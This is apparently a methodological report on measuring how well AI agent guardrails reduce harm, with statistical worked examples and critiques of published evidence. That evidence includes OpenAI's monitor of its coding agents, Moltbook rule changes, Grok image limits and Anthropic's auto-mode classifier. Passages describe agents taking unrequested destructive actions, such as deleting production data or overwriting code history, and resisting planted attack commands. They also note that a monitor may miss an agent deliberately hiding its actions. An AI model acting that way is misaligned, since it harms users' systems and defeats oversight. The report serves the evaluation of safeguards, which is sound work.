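| Ordinary regression | 27.0% | 11.5% to 39.8% |
| Newey–West | 27.0% | 6.4% to 43.1% |
| Best-fitting error model | 27.9% | 5.1% to 45.2% |
| Prais–Winsten | 26.4% | −2.2% to 47.0% |

Bottomley and colleagues prefer Prais–Winsten. In their simulations of series with 50 points or fewer, its 95% intervals contained the true effect 88% of the time, compared with 84% for ordinary regression and 74% for Newey–West. Surprisingly, the worst result (65%) came from fitting the kind of model that had generated the data, because this required estimating three correlation parameters from very little information. For series under 20 points they suggest REML or ordinary regression, so they disagree with Turner and colleagues less than the title implies.

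Newey–West is the method to avoid, because it can produce many false positives when periods are correlated. Linden (2026), in *Multiple-group (Controlled) Interrupted Time Series Analysis with Higher-Order Autoregressive Errors*, simulated one treated series with four comparison series. When the correlation was strong and lasted several periods, Newey–West's false positive rate for a change in slope rose from about 22% with 10 periods to between 50% and 57% with 100, while Prais–Winsten's stayed at about 13% or below. For outcomes that are proportions, *Beta Regression with Autoregressive Errors for Interrupted Time Series Analysis* (2026) found that neither method it tested fully handled such correlation.

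### Counts that vary more than Poisson

Turner, Bottomley and Linden all simulated continuous, bell-shaped outcomes. Weekly counts of deleted databases are small whole numbers, so a Poisson model usually suits them better. That model assumes the variance equals the mean, but real counts often vary more than that (overdispersion).

The excess can be enormous. *Can dual active ingredient Interceptor® G2 insecticide-treated net (ITN) replace indoor residual*, a study of monthly malaria cases in Côte d'Ivoire, found a variance about 118 times what a Poisson model allows. The simplest correction, a quasi-Poisson model, keeps the same estimate and multiplies the standard error by the square root of the excess, which is about 11 here. The study preferred a negative binomial model, which lets the underlying rate vary between periods. The variance is then

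μ + αμ²

where μ is the expected count and α measures how much the underlying rate varies.

Because the formula squares μ, the variance gets closer to the Poisson value as incidents become rarer. If α is 0.05, Team's 20 destructive actions a week have a variance of 20 + 0.05 × 400 = 40, twice the Poisson value. For a harm that happens once a week, the variance is 1.05, only 5% above the Poisson value. *Changes in antibiotic prophylaxis prescribing and infective endocarditis admissions*, a study of a heart infection in England and Scotland, shows the same pattern. The variance was 1.4 to 7 times the Poisson value for hospital admissions, and 118 to 1,356 times for the antibiotic prescriptions meant to prevent them.

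A negative binomial model still treats weeks as independent, so it doesn't correct for autocorrelation. If both plans' counts had twice the Poisson variance and a weekly correlation of 1/3, the variance of the estimate would be 3.75 times the original. The interval would run from 0.31 to 1.04, so a guardrail that appeared to prevent 44% of harm might have had no effect. Some models handle both the extra variance and the correlation by letting the underlying rate drift from week to week, as in the simulations of *A novel correction method for modelling parameter-driven autocorrelated time series*. But these models have more parameters, and 24 weeks is not much data for estimating them.

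### Three incidents before, none after

The formulas above rely on approximations that fail when counts are very small. For example, if Team had three severe incidents in weeks 1 to 12, each the loss of a customer's entire live database, and none in weeks 13 to 24, severe harm would appear to have fallen by 100%.

An exact test takes the total of three as given and asks how they would fall by chance. If the guardrail did nothing and both periods had the same number of sessions, each incident was equally likely to land in either one. The chance that all three landed before the guardrail is

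(1/2)³ = 0.125

The one-sided p-value of 0.125 is well above the usual 0.05 threshold. Five incidents before the guardrail and none after would give 0.031. The test also assumes that analysts did not choose the dates because of the incidents. If they picked the earlier 12 weeks because those weeks were unusually bad, 0.125 is too low.

Adding a comparison group can weaken the evidence further. Suppose Enterprise had two severe incidents in each period. The two plans then had seven incidents in total, three on Team and four on Enterprise, and two of the seven happened in the later weeks. If the guardrail did nothing, those two were equally likely to be any two of the seven, and the chance that neither was on Team is (4/7) × (3/6) = 0.29.

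The later period does put a limit on how common severe harm can be. If the expected number of incidents is m, the Poisson chance of seeing none is e⁻ᵐ, which is 5% when m is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore

3 / 600,000 = 5 per million sessions

Team recorded the same rate before the guardrail, with three severe incidents in 600,000 sessions, so twelve weeks without a severe incident are compatible with no improvement.

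### How many incidents a study needs

Analysts can work out in advance how many incidents they need. Suppose they compare two periods of equal length and the guardrail halves harm. If there are a incidents before, there will be about a/2 after, and the variance of the log rate ratio is 1/a + 2/a = 3/a. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 for the 5% threshold plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). On the log scale, halving is a change of 0.693, so

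a = 3 × (2.8 / 0.693)² ≈ 49

An equal-sized comparison group whose rate doesn't change adds two more counts of about a, which raises the variance to 5/a. Each plan then needs about 82 incidents before the guardrail. Controlling for causes that affect both plans therefore requires two-thirds more incidents on the guarded plan.

| True fall in harm | Earlier incidents needed, simple comparison | Earlier incidents needed on each plan, with comparison group |
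|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 29 |
| 50% | 49 | 82 |
| 30% | 150 | 273 |
| 20% | 355 | 670 |

The team has 20 destructive actions a week, so it reaches 82 events in just over four weeks. Severe incidents, at three every 12 weeks, would take more than six years to reach 82, and the study would then need another six years with the guardrail. These figures assume that weeks are independent. With a correlation of 1/3 between consecutive weeks, the required number rises by a factor of 1.875, from 82 to about 153. For a single series, *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length* (Linden, 2025) found that the effect also has to be larger to be detected if the change comes early or late in the record instead of halfway through.

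A study that is too small tends to overstate any effect it finds. With 10 incidents before the guardrail, a fall is significant at the 5% level in a two-sided exact test only if there are 2 or fewer incidents afterwards. Even if the guardrail truly halves incidents, the observed fall must therefore be at least 80% to be significant. If companies publish only their significant results, modest guardrails will appear much more effective than they are.

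### Making do with few incidents

Waiting long enough to collect more severe incidents means including several model updates in the window. A longer history before the guardrail helps only to a point, because the number of incidents after it soon limits the precision of the estimate. Analysts would need about 25 incidents after the guardrail to detect a halving of the incident rate if both periods were the same length, and about 16 even if they knew the earlier rate perfectly.

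Analysts can collect enough incidents sooner by combining several kinds of harm, if the guardrail affects them all. Suppose Team has 20 password leaks a week as well as its 20 deletions. If the guardrail halves both, analysts collect the 49 earlier incidents they need in 9 days instead of 17. If it halves only deletions, the combined count falls by a quarter, and they need about 221 earlier incidents, which takes five and a half weeks. So they should combine only the harms that the guardrail's design ought to prevent, and choose them before looking at the results.

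Near misses are more common than disasters, so they can serve as a proxy when disasters are few. An agent might delete a database that the customer can restore from a backup. If one deletion in 50 is unrecoverable, and that proportion stays the same, halving deletions also halves disasters. But a guardrail can easily change the proportion. One that recognises common deletion commands would stop most routine mistakes and miss the unusual ones, which may be those that also destroy the backups. Blocked attempts are an even worse proxy because retries inflate the count. A near miss is worth counting only if the harmful command ran and a backup or luck limited the damage.

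### Borrowing from similar accounts

When a company gives a guardrail first to the customers with the worst records, small counts cause bias as well as uncertainty, because those customers' rates would probably have fallen anyway. Road engineers have the same problem when they repair junctions after a bad year. The road-safety researcher Ezra Hauer popularised a remedy, an empirical Bayes estimate that mixes each site's record with the average for similar sites. For an account, it is

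expected incidents = w × (average for similar accounts) + (1 − w) × (the account's own count)

with w = 1 / (1 + αμ), where μ is the average for similar accounts and α is the same measure of variation as in the negative binomial model. If similar accounts hardly differ from each other, α is small and the estimate stays near their average. If they differ a lot, the account's own record gets more weight.

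Suppose an account had 6 incidents in the 12 weeks before it got the guardrail and 3 in the 12 weeks after. Similar accounts averaged 2, and α is 0.5. Then w is 1/2 and the expected count without the guardrail is 4, so the estimated reduction is 25% rather than 50%.

The method needs a group of similar accounts that the company did not select for their bad records, and it cannot detect whether one account is riskier for a reason nobody recorded. It corrects the average over many accounts better than the figure for any one of them. It does not work for a guardrail introduced to a whole plan at once when there are no similar plans to borrow information from.

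### Checking every week

Few companies will wait 12 weeks before looking at the results. If they test every week and stop at the first significant result, a useless guardrail has about a one in five chance of appearing to work within 12 weeks. They can keep that chance near 5% by requiring a p-value below about 0.01 at each check.

For rare incidents, analysts can instead keep a running score of how much better a halved rate explains the data than an unchanged one. If the old rate would have produced m incidents by now and there have been x, the score is

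(1/2)ˣ × e^(m/2)

A company that waits for the score to reach 20 can check it as often as it likes, and a useless guardrail will still pass at most 5% of the time. If the old rate was three severe incidents every 12 weeks, the score reaches 20 after 24 weeks without one. Each incident adds about five and a half weeks to the wait. A single test on a date fixed in advance would need only 12 weeks without an incident, so being able to check early doubles the minimum wait.

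Both calculations treat the old rate as known, which overstates the certainty because that rate comes from only three incidents. A count of three is compatible with a true average from 0.6 to 8.8. If the average was 0.6, 12 weeks with no incidents would have been the most likely outcome even without the guardrail.

### No severe alerts in tens of millions of sessions

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports the largest published example of a zero count. OpenAI's monitor uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to review the actions and reasoning of the company's own coding agents after each session, and people then review the suspicious cases. Over five months and tens of millions of sessions, the monitor raised no alerts at the highest severity and about 1,000 at moderate severity.

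If "tens of millions" means 20 million, the zero-event bound is 3 in 20 million, or 0.15 per million sessions. This bound applies to alerts. To bound harm, analysts have to divide it by r, the share of harmful sessions that the monitor catches.

| Share of severe cases the monitor catches | Upper bound per million sessions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 15 |

Nobody has measured r for the most severe cases, because the monitor has never found one. OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged everything employees had reported on their own. This is reassuring about harm that employees notice, but an agent deliberately hiding its actions would be harder for both employees and the monitor to catch. Testing a monitor on known cases helps. OpenAI tested a later monitor for long-running agents by replaying a small set of environments in which a model had previously pursued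 misaligned actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of those actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. A monitor would have to catch all of 29 realistic severe cases for a company to be 95% confident that r is at least 90% for cases like those.

The bound also assumes that sessions are independent. Millions of sessions with the same model on similar tasks may contain few chances for an unusual failure, and one new tool or instruction could then trigger it many times in a day. The count of zero also excludes traffic the monitor didn't cover, which was less than 0.1% of the total and came mostly from custom or local setups. Out of 20 million sessions, that could be up to 20,000.

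The moderate alerts are far more useful for judging a new guardrail. If alerts are independent and each of two five-month periods would have about 1,000 of them with nothing changed, a simple comparison could detect a fall of around 12%. This comparison can't be made for the most severe harm, because its count is already zero and a guardrail cannot lower it.

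## What have before-and-after measurements of live AI systems found?

Most published evidence about guardrails comes from test tasks. In *AIR*, for example, a coding agent caused 54 incidents on 100 sampled tasks. The agent caused 6 after the system wrote guardrail rules from those incidents, and none after another round of rule-writing. Dai and Wang had reviewers compare runs of the same tasks with and without their guardrail, which prevented an abnormal action in 129 of 300 runs and introduced a new one in 7 runs. Tests like these avoid most of the problems of session logs because they hold the tasks and the model fixed, but they can't show what a guardrail does in ordinary use.

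There are few public measurements from live systems. The most complete is an academic study of a social network for AI agents. The others are company figures for a chatbot and a coding agent, an outside group's counts of images from an image generator, and one developer's audit of their own sessions. None of them uses a comparison group to estimate a guardrail's effect. The studies of Change.org and Security Copilot did use comparison groups, but the AI tools they evaluated were not guardrails.

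### Six rule changes on Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-like forum whose members are AI agents. They run on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that people install on their own machines. Each agent regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it, so Moltbook can change what the agents do by editing the checklist. For *Form Without Function* (2026), Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 27 January to 9 March 2026. They also found 41 archived copies of the checklist and two other instruction files in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive.

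Researchers compared successive copies and identified six changes. They then compared activity in the seven days before each change with activity in the seven days after it, except that the period after the last change was only four days.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Agents check the site every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
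| 8 February | Cap of 3 posts and 20 comments in a new agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent fell from 32.9 to 4.0 (88%) |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the General community | Crypto posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day (83%) |
| 25 February | Puzzles to verify posts, and looser rules on following other agents | Posts rose by 160%, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% |
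| About 1 March | New checklist, with an instruction not to post just because time has passed | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day (48%) |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints change agents' behaviour immediately, while agents ignore soft guidance until it becomes a step in the checklist. If they are right, this would matter to any company choosing between a guardrail that blocks actions and one that gives agents instructions.

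The design is too weak to support so firm a conclusion. The changes came so close together that each of the first five comparisons includes at least one other change. There is no comparison group, and the population was growing fast, with 24,478 new agents joining in the week before the caps and 68,629 in the week after. The three most active agents also wrote about 27% of all posts and comments, so one operator's script could shift the averages for the whole site.

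### The caps on new agents

A cap limits the number of actions an agent can take, which is what this comparison measures. If an agent would have written 500 comments on its first day and the server stops it at 20, its recorded actions fall even if its behaviour is otherwise the same. The fall would show that the server enforced the cap, but not whether the agents became less harmful.

The caps do not appear to be the main cause of the fall. New agents' first-day posts hardly changed, from 3.78 to 3.57, and the later average is still above the cap of 3. Either some agents got round the cap or the researchers' "first day" covers more than 24 hours. Nearly all of the fall came from comments, which dropped from about 29 per new agent to 0.4. A cap of 20 comments doesn't explain an average that low.

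Comments had fallen by more than 99% across the whole site, from a peak of 2.2 million in a single day between 4 and 6 February, in the week before the caps, to below 10,000 a day on 11 and 12 February. The caps did not apply to agents more than a day old, so those agents could have served as a comparison group. Given the size of the site-wide fall, their comments must have dropped sharply too. Subtracting that drop would probably remove most of the 88%.

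### The ban on crypto promotion

The 83% fall in crypto posts has a similar explanation. Crypto's share of posts in the General community fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. Dividing the daily counts of crypto posts by these shares gives about 59,400 total posts a day before the ban and 11,700 after it. Posts on other subjects therefore fell by 79%, although the ban did not cover them.

If those other posts show what would have happened to crypto posts anyway, the rate ratio for the ban is

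(4,167 / 24,055) / (7,500 / 35,300) = 0.82

That is a fall of 18% instead of 83%. The rest of the drop probably reflects an unusual week before the ban, because posting across the site had surged to 148,897 a day on 11 and 12 February.

Even the 18% depends on the dates chosen. Crypto's share averaged 35.7% in the week after the ban and 15.1% in the week before 25 February. In the week after 25 February it averaged 53.1%, which is higher than before the ban. Zerhoudi and colleagues list later changes, none of which repealed the ban. They suggest that crypto promoters got past the new puzzles or took advantage of the looser rules on following. Crypto's share varies so much from week to week that comparing two weeks can't isolate the effect of one sentence in an instruction file.

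### Did the verification puzzles fail?

On Moltbook, an agent has to solve an obfuscated arithmetic problem before its post becomes public (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*). If it fails or runs out of time, the post stays pending and other users can't see it. Zerhoudi and colleagues judge that these puzzles failed, because spam nearly doubled as a share of posts. But Moltbook loosened its rules on following at the same time, and the spam share seems to include posts that the puzzles held back.

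The share of posts with verified status fell from 60.3% to 27.6% while total posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day. Verified posts rose by only 19%, from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day, while all posts rose by 160%. The puzzles may have held back most of the additional posts. To find out whether the puzzles reduced the spam that users saw, analysts would need to count spam among verified posts only, just as they would count harmful actions that agents carried out separately from attempts that were blocked.

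The date of the change is also uncertain. In the week before 25 February, 28.7% of posts were already pending, so some kind of verification was probably running before the instruction file mentioned it.

### Hard constraints and soft guidance

The evidence for hard constraints depends on how Zerhoudi and colleagues classify the changes. They count two instructions as hard constraints, though an agent could disobey either one and still post. They call the crypto ban a content filter, but the text they quote is "Do NOT post cryptocurrency promotion, NFT, or financial spam in m/general." They attribute the fall in posts in March to the other instruction, "do NOT post just because it's been a while".

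The comment limit of 31 January and the puzzles were both hard constraints, but the limit had no visible effect, and Zerhoudi and colleagues count the puzzles as a failure. Their figures no longer favour hard constraints if we classify the changes by how they worked instead of by what happened afterwards.

Their claim about the checklist also has mixed support. The March version made replying to comments on the agent's own posts the top priority, but the share of threads in which the post's author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. It also included a step to upvote posts and comments that the agent enjoyed. The share of comments with an upvote rose slightly, from 4.4% to 4.8%, but the share of posts with one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. Four days may be too short to see an effect, and the 48% fall in posts began from the high level that followed the February changes.

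Running agents side by side avoids some of these problems. Wilson and colleagues put 13 agents with different settings on Moltbook in the same week, so any site-wide change affected all of them. Two had to check each action for accuracy, safety and validity before taking it. Among agents without memory, the one with this rule posted in 11 communities and the one without it posted in 5. Among agents with memory, the one with the rule posted in 4 and the one without it posted in 8. Chance could explain this reversal because there was only one agent for each combination. The study also measured style and range of topics, not harm.

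### A security breach in the middle of the record

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) examines a much larger disruption. Moltbook went offline after security researchers found its database open to anyone. When it restarted on 3 February, the site had reset every agent's access token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

The agents active after the restart differed from those active before it. Li treats irregular posting times as a sign that a person is prompting the agent. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular times, compared with 36.9% overall. Promotional posts rose from 20.1% of all posts before the breach to 28.0% after it. The week before the February caps includes this restart, so some of the change after the caps may reflect which owners had reconnected their agents.

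Li's dates for the outage are hard to reconcile. Li reports a 44-hour outage, but the stated start and end times are about 68 hours apart. The site should have been offline on 2 February under either duration, yet Li counts comments from that day, and Zerhoudi and colleagues chart a spike in activity. Analysts who relied on the published dates could treat active days as part of the outage or exclude the wrong days.

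Individual operators could also distort the record. In Li's data, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, nearly all on 5 February. Li reports that their share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened. But Li's method of collecting comments changed at the same time. Li collected every comment up to 5 February, and after that mainly those on posts with at least 20 comments. The four accounts had mostly targeted new posts with few upvotes, so the change in sampling could explain some of the drop.

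### Limits on Grok's images

In December 2025, users of the social network X increasingly asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs so that real people appeared undressed. In the brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), the European non-profit AI Forensics reports that 53% of the images it collected from Grok's account between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal attire. X restricted image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January. On 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10%.

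Verified users made 22% of the images before the restriction and virtually all of them afterwards. If just under 10% of verified users' images had always shown minimal attire, compared with about 65% of everyone else's, this change in users would explain the entire fall in the overall share. The brief does not give the earlier figure for verified users, which would settle whether it does.

Demand may also have been falling. Firstpost cites a forensic analysis that found use of the feature peaked on 2 January, a week before the restriction. French authorities opened an investigation the same day. DW reports that X later said it had blocked such edits for all users, including subscribers. AI Forensics dates that statement to 15 January, after the fall it had measured. X may have introduced the block before announcing it, or the earlier restriction and the public outcry may have caused the fall.

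The count also covers only one way to use Grok. CNN (2026) reported that an edit button on X and Grok's separate website still let people make images without paying. AI Forensics says that Grok could still produce sexualised images of people on 20 January. Its figures show that a much smaller share of the images from Grok's account on X were sexualised, but they don't measure how many such images were made elsewhere.

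### OpenAI's figures for sensitive conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that an update to ChatGPT had reduced undesired responses in such conversations by 65% to 80%. The report covers three kinds of conversation and measures the change in three ways. ChatGPT is a chatbot, so the outcome measured is what it writes rather than actions it executes.

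| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired responses, live traffic | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired responses, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Acceptable responses in automated tests, before and after | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

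The headline range comes from live traffic. Converted to the same form, the automated scores show that undesired responses fell by 89%, 61% and 94%. The clinicians found much smaller improvements, which is surprising because they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the live figures compare it with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Unless that version was worse than GPT-4o, the clinicians must have used harder cases or stricter standards.

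All nine comparisons favour the new model, so it is probably better by OpenAI's definition. The size of the improvement in ordinary use is much less certain. OpenAI gives no confidence intervals, dates or numbers of conversations for the live figures. It also warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the results significantly, and that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. Clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of judgements.

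A change in the detector could by itself cause a large fall in the measured rate. Suppose the model responds badly in 20% of severe conversations and 5% of mild ones. If the detector finds only severe conversations, the measured rate is 20%. If engineers widen it so that three-quarters of the conversations it finds are mild, the rate falls to 8.75%, even though the model has not changed. OpenAI does not say that it changed its detector between the two periods, but it describes its definitions and methods as still developing.

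The figures also reflect several changes at once. Besides updating the model, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and sent some sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. It attributes the 65% fall for self-harm to the model and the added safeguards together. OpenAI also used its detailed definitions of a good response to guide both the training and the measurement, so a response could meet them without helping the user.

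### One developer's session logs

*Guardrail effectiveness audit ships* (2026), a developer's journal entry from May, describes an attempt to use interrupted time series analysis on the developer's own agent logs. The audit covered 771 sessions, 123 guardrails and other interventions, and 150 ways the agent could fail, but it had no data for 140 of those 150.

The best result was a "100% reduction" in a fault involving Gmail, from five occurrences to none, after the developer added a script that blocks the call. If both periods had the same exposure, a useless guardrail would produce that pattern about 3% of the time. But the developer had data on ten kinds of failure, and if each had five incidents, useless guardrails would produce the pattern in at least one of them about 27% of the time. The four attempts that the script blocked are better evidence, because they show that the agent was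 still trying to make the call and the script stopped it.

The developer acknowledges choosing guardrails in response to the most recent failures, so failure rates could have fallen afterward through regression to the mean alone. Another guardrail, meant to prevent database destruction, appeared to raise the failure rate from 0 to 0.05. The developer says this guardrail revealed a fault that did not appear in the earlier logs.

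### What Anthropic has measured about auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode has more published evidence. In Anthropic's study with planted commands, the classifier blocked 89% of them and the 1,053 paid testers blocked 13.6%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so real users might block more. The study is a good comparison of the classifier and the testers on the same commands, but it includes no live incidents.

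The classifier did somewhat worse on the 52 real overreaching actions, missing 17%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found most of the cases because an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. Engineers also used these cases to tune the classifier's first stage, so the miss rate could be higher on new cases.

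In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, it treated a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the code's history. This mistake is less likely with a planted command that is clearly dangerous.

One test used attacks hidden in web pages and files against Anthropic's newest models. With no permission checks, 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average, which is less than one in 720. In auto mode, none of 720 attempts succeeded. The models already resisted nearly all of the attacks without auto mode, so the test could hardly show any benefit from it.

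### Harm in live auto mode sessions

Anthropic's only comparison of harm in live use covers flagged sessions. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the severity of any harm in each session, such as deleting rows from a production database, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

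Anthropic does not say how many sessions its safety pipeline flagged in each mode. The comparison would reverse if the pipeline flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones (6.3 / 2.4). For example, if it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the rates among all sessions would be 6.3 and 7.2 per 10,000. The data also come only from accounts that agreed to let Anthropic use their sessions for training and analysis.

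Users' accounts suggest another reason for the gap. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports interviews with customers who use auto mode for most of their work. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, switches out of auto mode for his most sensitive work on production systems and checks each action himself. Kai Zhou at Nuro, a self-driving company, does the same for work that affects other teams. If many users do this, the riskiest tasks end up in the manual group, which would then have more harm even if both kinds of review were equally good.

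Session length could bias the comparison the other way. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If auto mode sessions contain more actions, they have more chances to cause harm, so a per-session comparison would understate auto mode's advantage per action.

### What a comparison between plans could show

The change of default on 14 August 2026 applied to the Pro, Max and Team plans, but not to Enterprise or to customers who use Claude through Anthropic's API or other companies' clouds. A difference-in-differences study could compare harm in the two groups. Because Anthropic chose the date, a sudden fall in harm in the first group would be hard to attribute to users moving their safer tasks into auto mode. Analysts would have to count all sessions in both groups, whichever mode they used, and grade a random sample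 of sessions as well as the flagged ones. Anthropic's announcements don't include such a comparison.

The earlier period should end on 7 August, when Anthropic announced the change. Anthropic also stopped charging users on the affected plans for the classifier's extra processing that day, so some of them may have switched early. The later period would have been short too, because Anthropic planned to extend the default to the remaining plans within about a month.

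This would measure the effect of changing the default, which is smaller than the effect of using auto mode because some users had already turned it on and Enterprise administrators could make it the default for their own organisations. Suppose the change moves an extra 40% of Team's sessions into auto mode, Enterprise stays the same, and auto mode halves harm in the sessions that move. If those sessions were as risky as the rest, Team's overall harm rate would fall by 20%. To detect that reliably, analysts would need about 670 incidents on each plan from before the change. Anthropic may have enough traffic to collect them quickly, but at the worked example's 20 incidents a week, it would take about eight months.

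An average across the plan could also hide opposite effects. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, and auto mode should help those users more than users who read every prompt. Analysts could group accounts by the mode they used in July, before the announcement, and compare each group with similar Enterprise accounts. They still couldn't rule out, as the cause of any difference, a new feature or a change in customers that affected only the Pro, Max and Team plans in the same weeks.

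## How well have these designs reproduced the results of randomised trials?

A company that gives everyone the guardrail cannot observe R, the harm rate it would have had without it. A randomised trial measures R through its control group, so researchers can use old trials to check quasi-experimental designs. In a within-study comparison, they keep the trial's treated group, discard its control group, estimate the effect with a quasi-experiment and compare the result with the trial's.

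Let T be the average outcome in the treated group, C the average in the randomised control group, and Q the quasi-experiment's estimate of R. The gap between the two estimated effects is

(T − Q) − (T − C) = C − Q

The treated group's outcome cancels, which leaves the error in estimating R and the chance variation in C. If the control group had 100 incidents, chance would typically move C by about 10%, so even a perfect quasi-experiment would differ from the trial's estimate by roughly that much.

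The economist Robert LaLonde began this line of research in 1986 using a randomised evaluation of the National Supported Work programme, which gave temporary jobs to people who had trouble finding work. He replaced the control group with people from national surveys and applied the standard statistical methods of the time, but the resulting estimates were often far from the trial's result. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024) reviews nearly four decades of later work and reaches the milder conclusion that nonexperimental methods sometimes reproduce a trial's result, and that researchers now have better tools for judging when they will.

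Job training is a hard test for these designs because people tend to sign up after losing work, when their earnings are likely to recover anyway. Similarly, customers may turn on a guardrail after an unusually bad month.

### Trials reanalysed as a single series

Fretheim, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *A reanalysis of cluster randomized trials showed interrupted time-series studies were valuable*, compared interrupted time series with the results of eight trials that had randomised whole clinics, hospitals or care homes. They set the control groups aside and fitted a segmented regression to the data from the treated groups. One trial tested two changes, so there were nine comparisons. In eight of them, the 95% confidence interval from the time series overlapped the one from the trial.

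Overlap between intervals is a lenient standard. In a trial of chest pain units in British hospitals, the units raised the share of chest pain patients who were admitted by an estimated 1.5 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 2.7 to a rise of 5.8. The single series gave a fall of 5.2 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 9.0. These intervals overlap, but a hospital manager would see a definite benefit only in the series result.

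Fretheim and colleagues point out that before the change, admissions had been rising slightly at the treated hospitals and falling slightly at the others. The trial's standard analysis ignored these trends, which may be why its result differs from the time-series result. That doesn't prove the time-series result is correct, because randomised groups can drift apart by chance over 11 months, and projecting a chance trend forward can create a false effect as easily as reveal a real one.

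The series worked best in an American trial of electronic alerts that told doctors when a patient's record seemed to omit a medical problem. Doctors immediately began to record many more problems, nothing changed in the control group, and all the methods gave similar estimates. The series also showed the effect fading, which the trial's investigator thought was because doctors had cleared a backlog in the first months.

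The series alone gave the wrong result in a trial that added short educational messages about diabetes to the test reports English doctors received. The share of blood sugar tests that met a target had been falling, and it stopped falling when the messages began. But the same thing happened among doctors who never received the messages, and the researchers could not find out why. This was the longest of the eight series, with 24 time points before the change and 35 after it, so a long record did not prevent the error. Once Fretheim and colleagues subtracted the control group's series, the estimate agreed with the trial's.

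A single series did even worse in Oregon, which held a lottery in 2008 to decide which low-income adults could apply for Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. Baicker and Svoronos (2019), in *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design*, show that using a single series instead of the lottery's control group would have given a large, statistically significant estimate in the wrong direction.

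One likely reason for the difference is how people entered the treated group. People chose to enter the Oregon lottery, some perhaps because they were ill or had just received large medical bills, so their use of health care would have changed over the following months with or without insurance. In the health service trials, researchers set the starting date and followed everyone who used a clinic or hospital. A guardrail that a company switches on for a whole plan, on a date it fixed months earlier, is more like the health service trials, while one that customers choose for themselves is more like the lottery. The good results from the health service trials also don't apply to a guardrail added days after an accident, because those trials weren't started in response to an unusually bad month.

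### Trials reanalysed with a comparison group

Most tests of comparison-group designs come from education and often use a comparative interrupted time series. This design measures how far each group departs from its own earlier trend and subtracts one departure from the other. The same calculation gave −1.0 for Team when each plan continued its own straight line.

*The Validity and Precision of the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design* (St. Clair, Hallberg and Cook, 2016) compared this design's estimates with the results of three trials of whole-school programmes. *The Internal Validity of the School-Level Comparative Interrupted Time Series Design* (Sims, Anders and Zieger, 2022) summarises the findings in school-level standard deviations, which measure how much average scores vary between schools. In the two trials where scores had followed a stable trend beforehand, the estimates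 came within 0.02 standard deviations of the trial results. In the third, where earlier scores had moved erratically, the estimates were substantially wrong.

The same three researchers found in *Examining the Internal Validity and Statistical Precision of the Comparative Interrupted Time Series Design* (2014) that extra time points improve the estimate if analysts model the difference in trends correctly, but can increase the bias if they don't.

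The errors are small on average. Coopersmith and colleagues combined 12 comparisons in *Internal and External Validity of the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design* (2022) and found an average bias between −0.01 and 0.042 standard deviations. All but one of the individual estimates fell within 0.10 of the benchmark. Sims and colleagues added four trials from English schools, with an average bias of 0.03.

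An error of that size matters more when the effect is small. Sims and colleagues cite three other comparisons in which the average error, ignoring its direction, was 0.05 to 0.08 school-level standard deviations. One of the English trials, of a programme in which teachers observed each other's lessons, estimated an effect of 0.15, so an error of 0.05 to 0.08 would be about a third to a half of the effect.

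The benchmarks are also imprecise. Another of the English trials randomised only 24 schools and estimated an effect of 0.26, with a 95% interval from about −0.8 to 1.3. Almost any quasi-experimental result would be consistent with such an imprecise estimate, which is why researchers average over several comparisons.

Ferraro and Miranda (2014) used a large experiment in which randomly chosen households received messages urging them to save water. When they had repeated measurements of each household's water use, they could reproduce the experimental result by matching households and then comparing changes over time. With much sparser data, simple difference-in-differences performed poorly, and matching followed by ordinary regression did best, although its accuracy depended on which households were in the sample.

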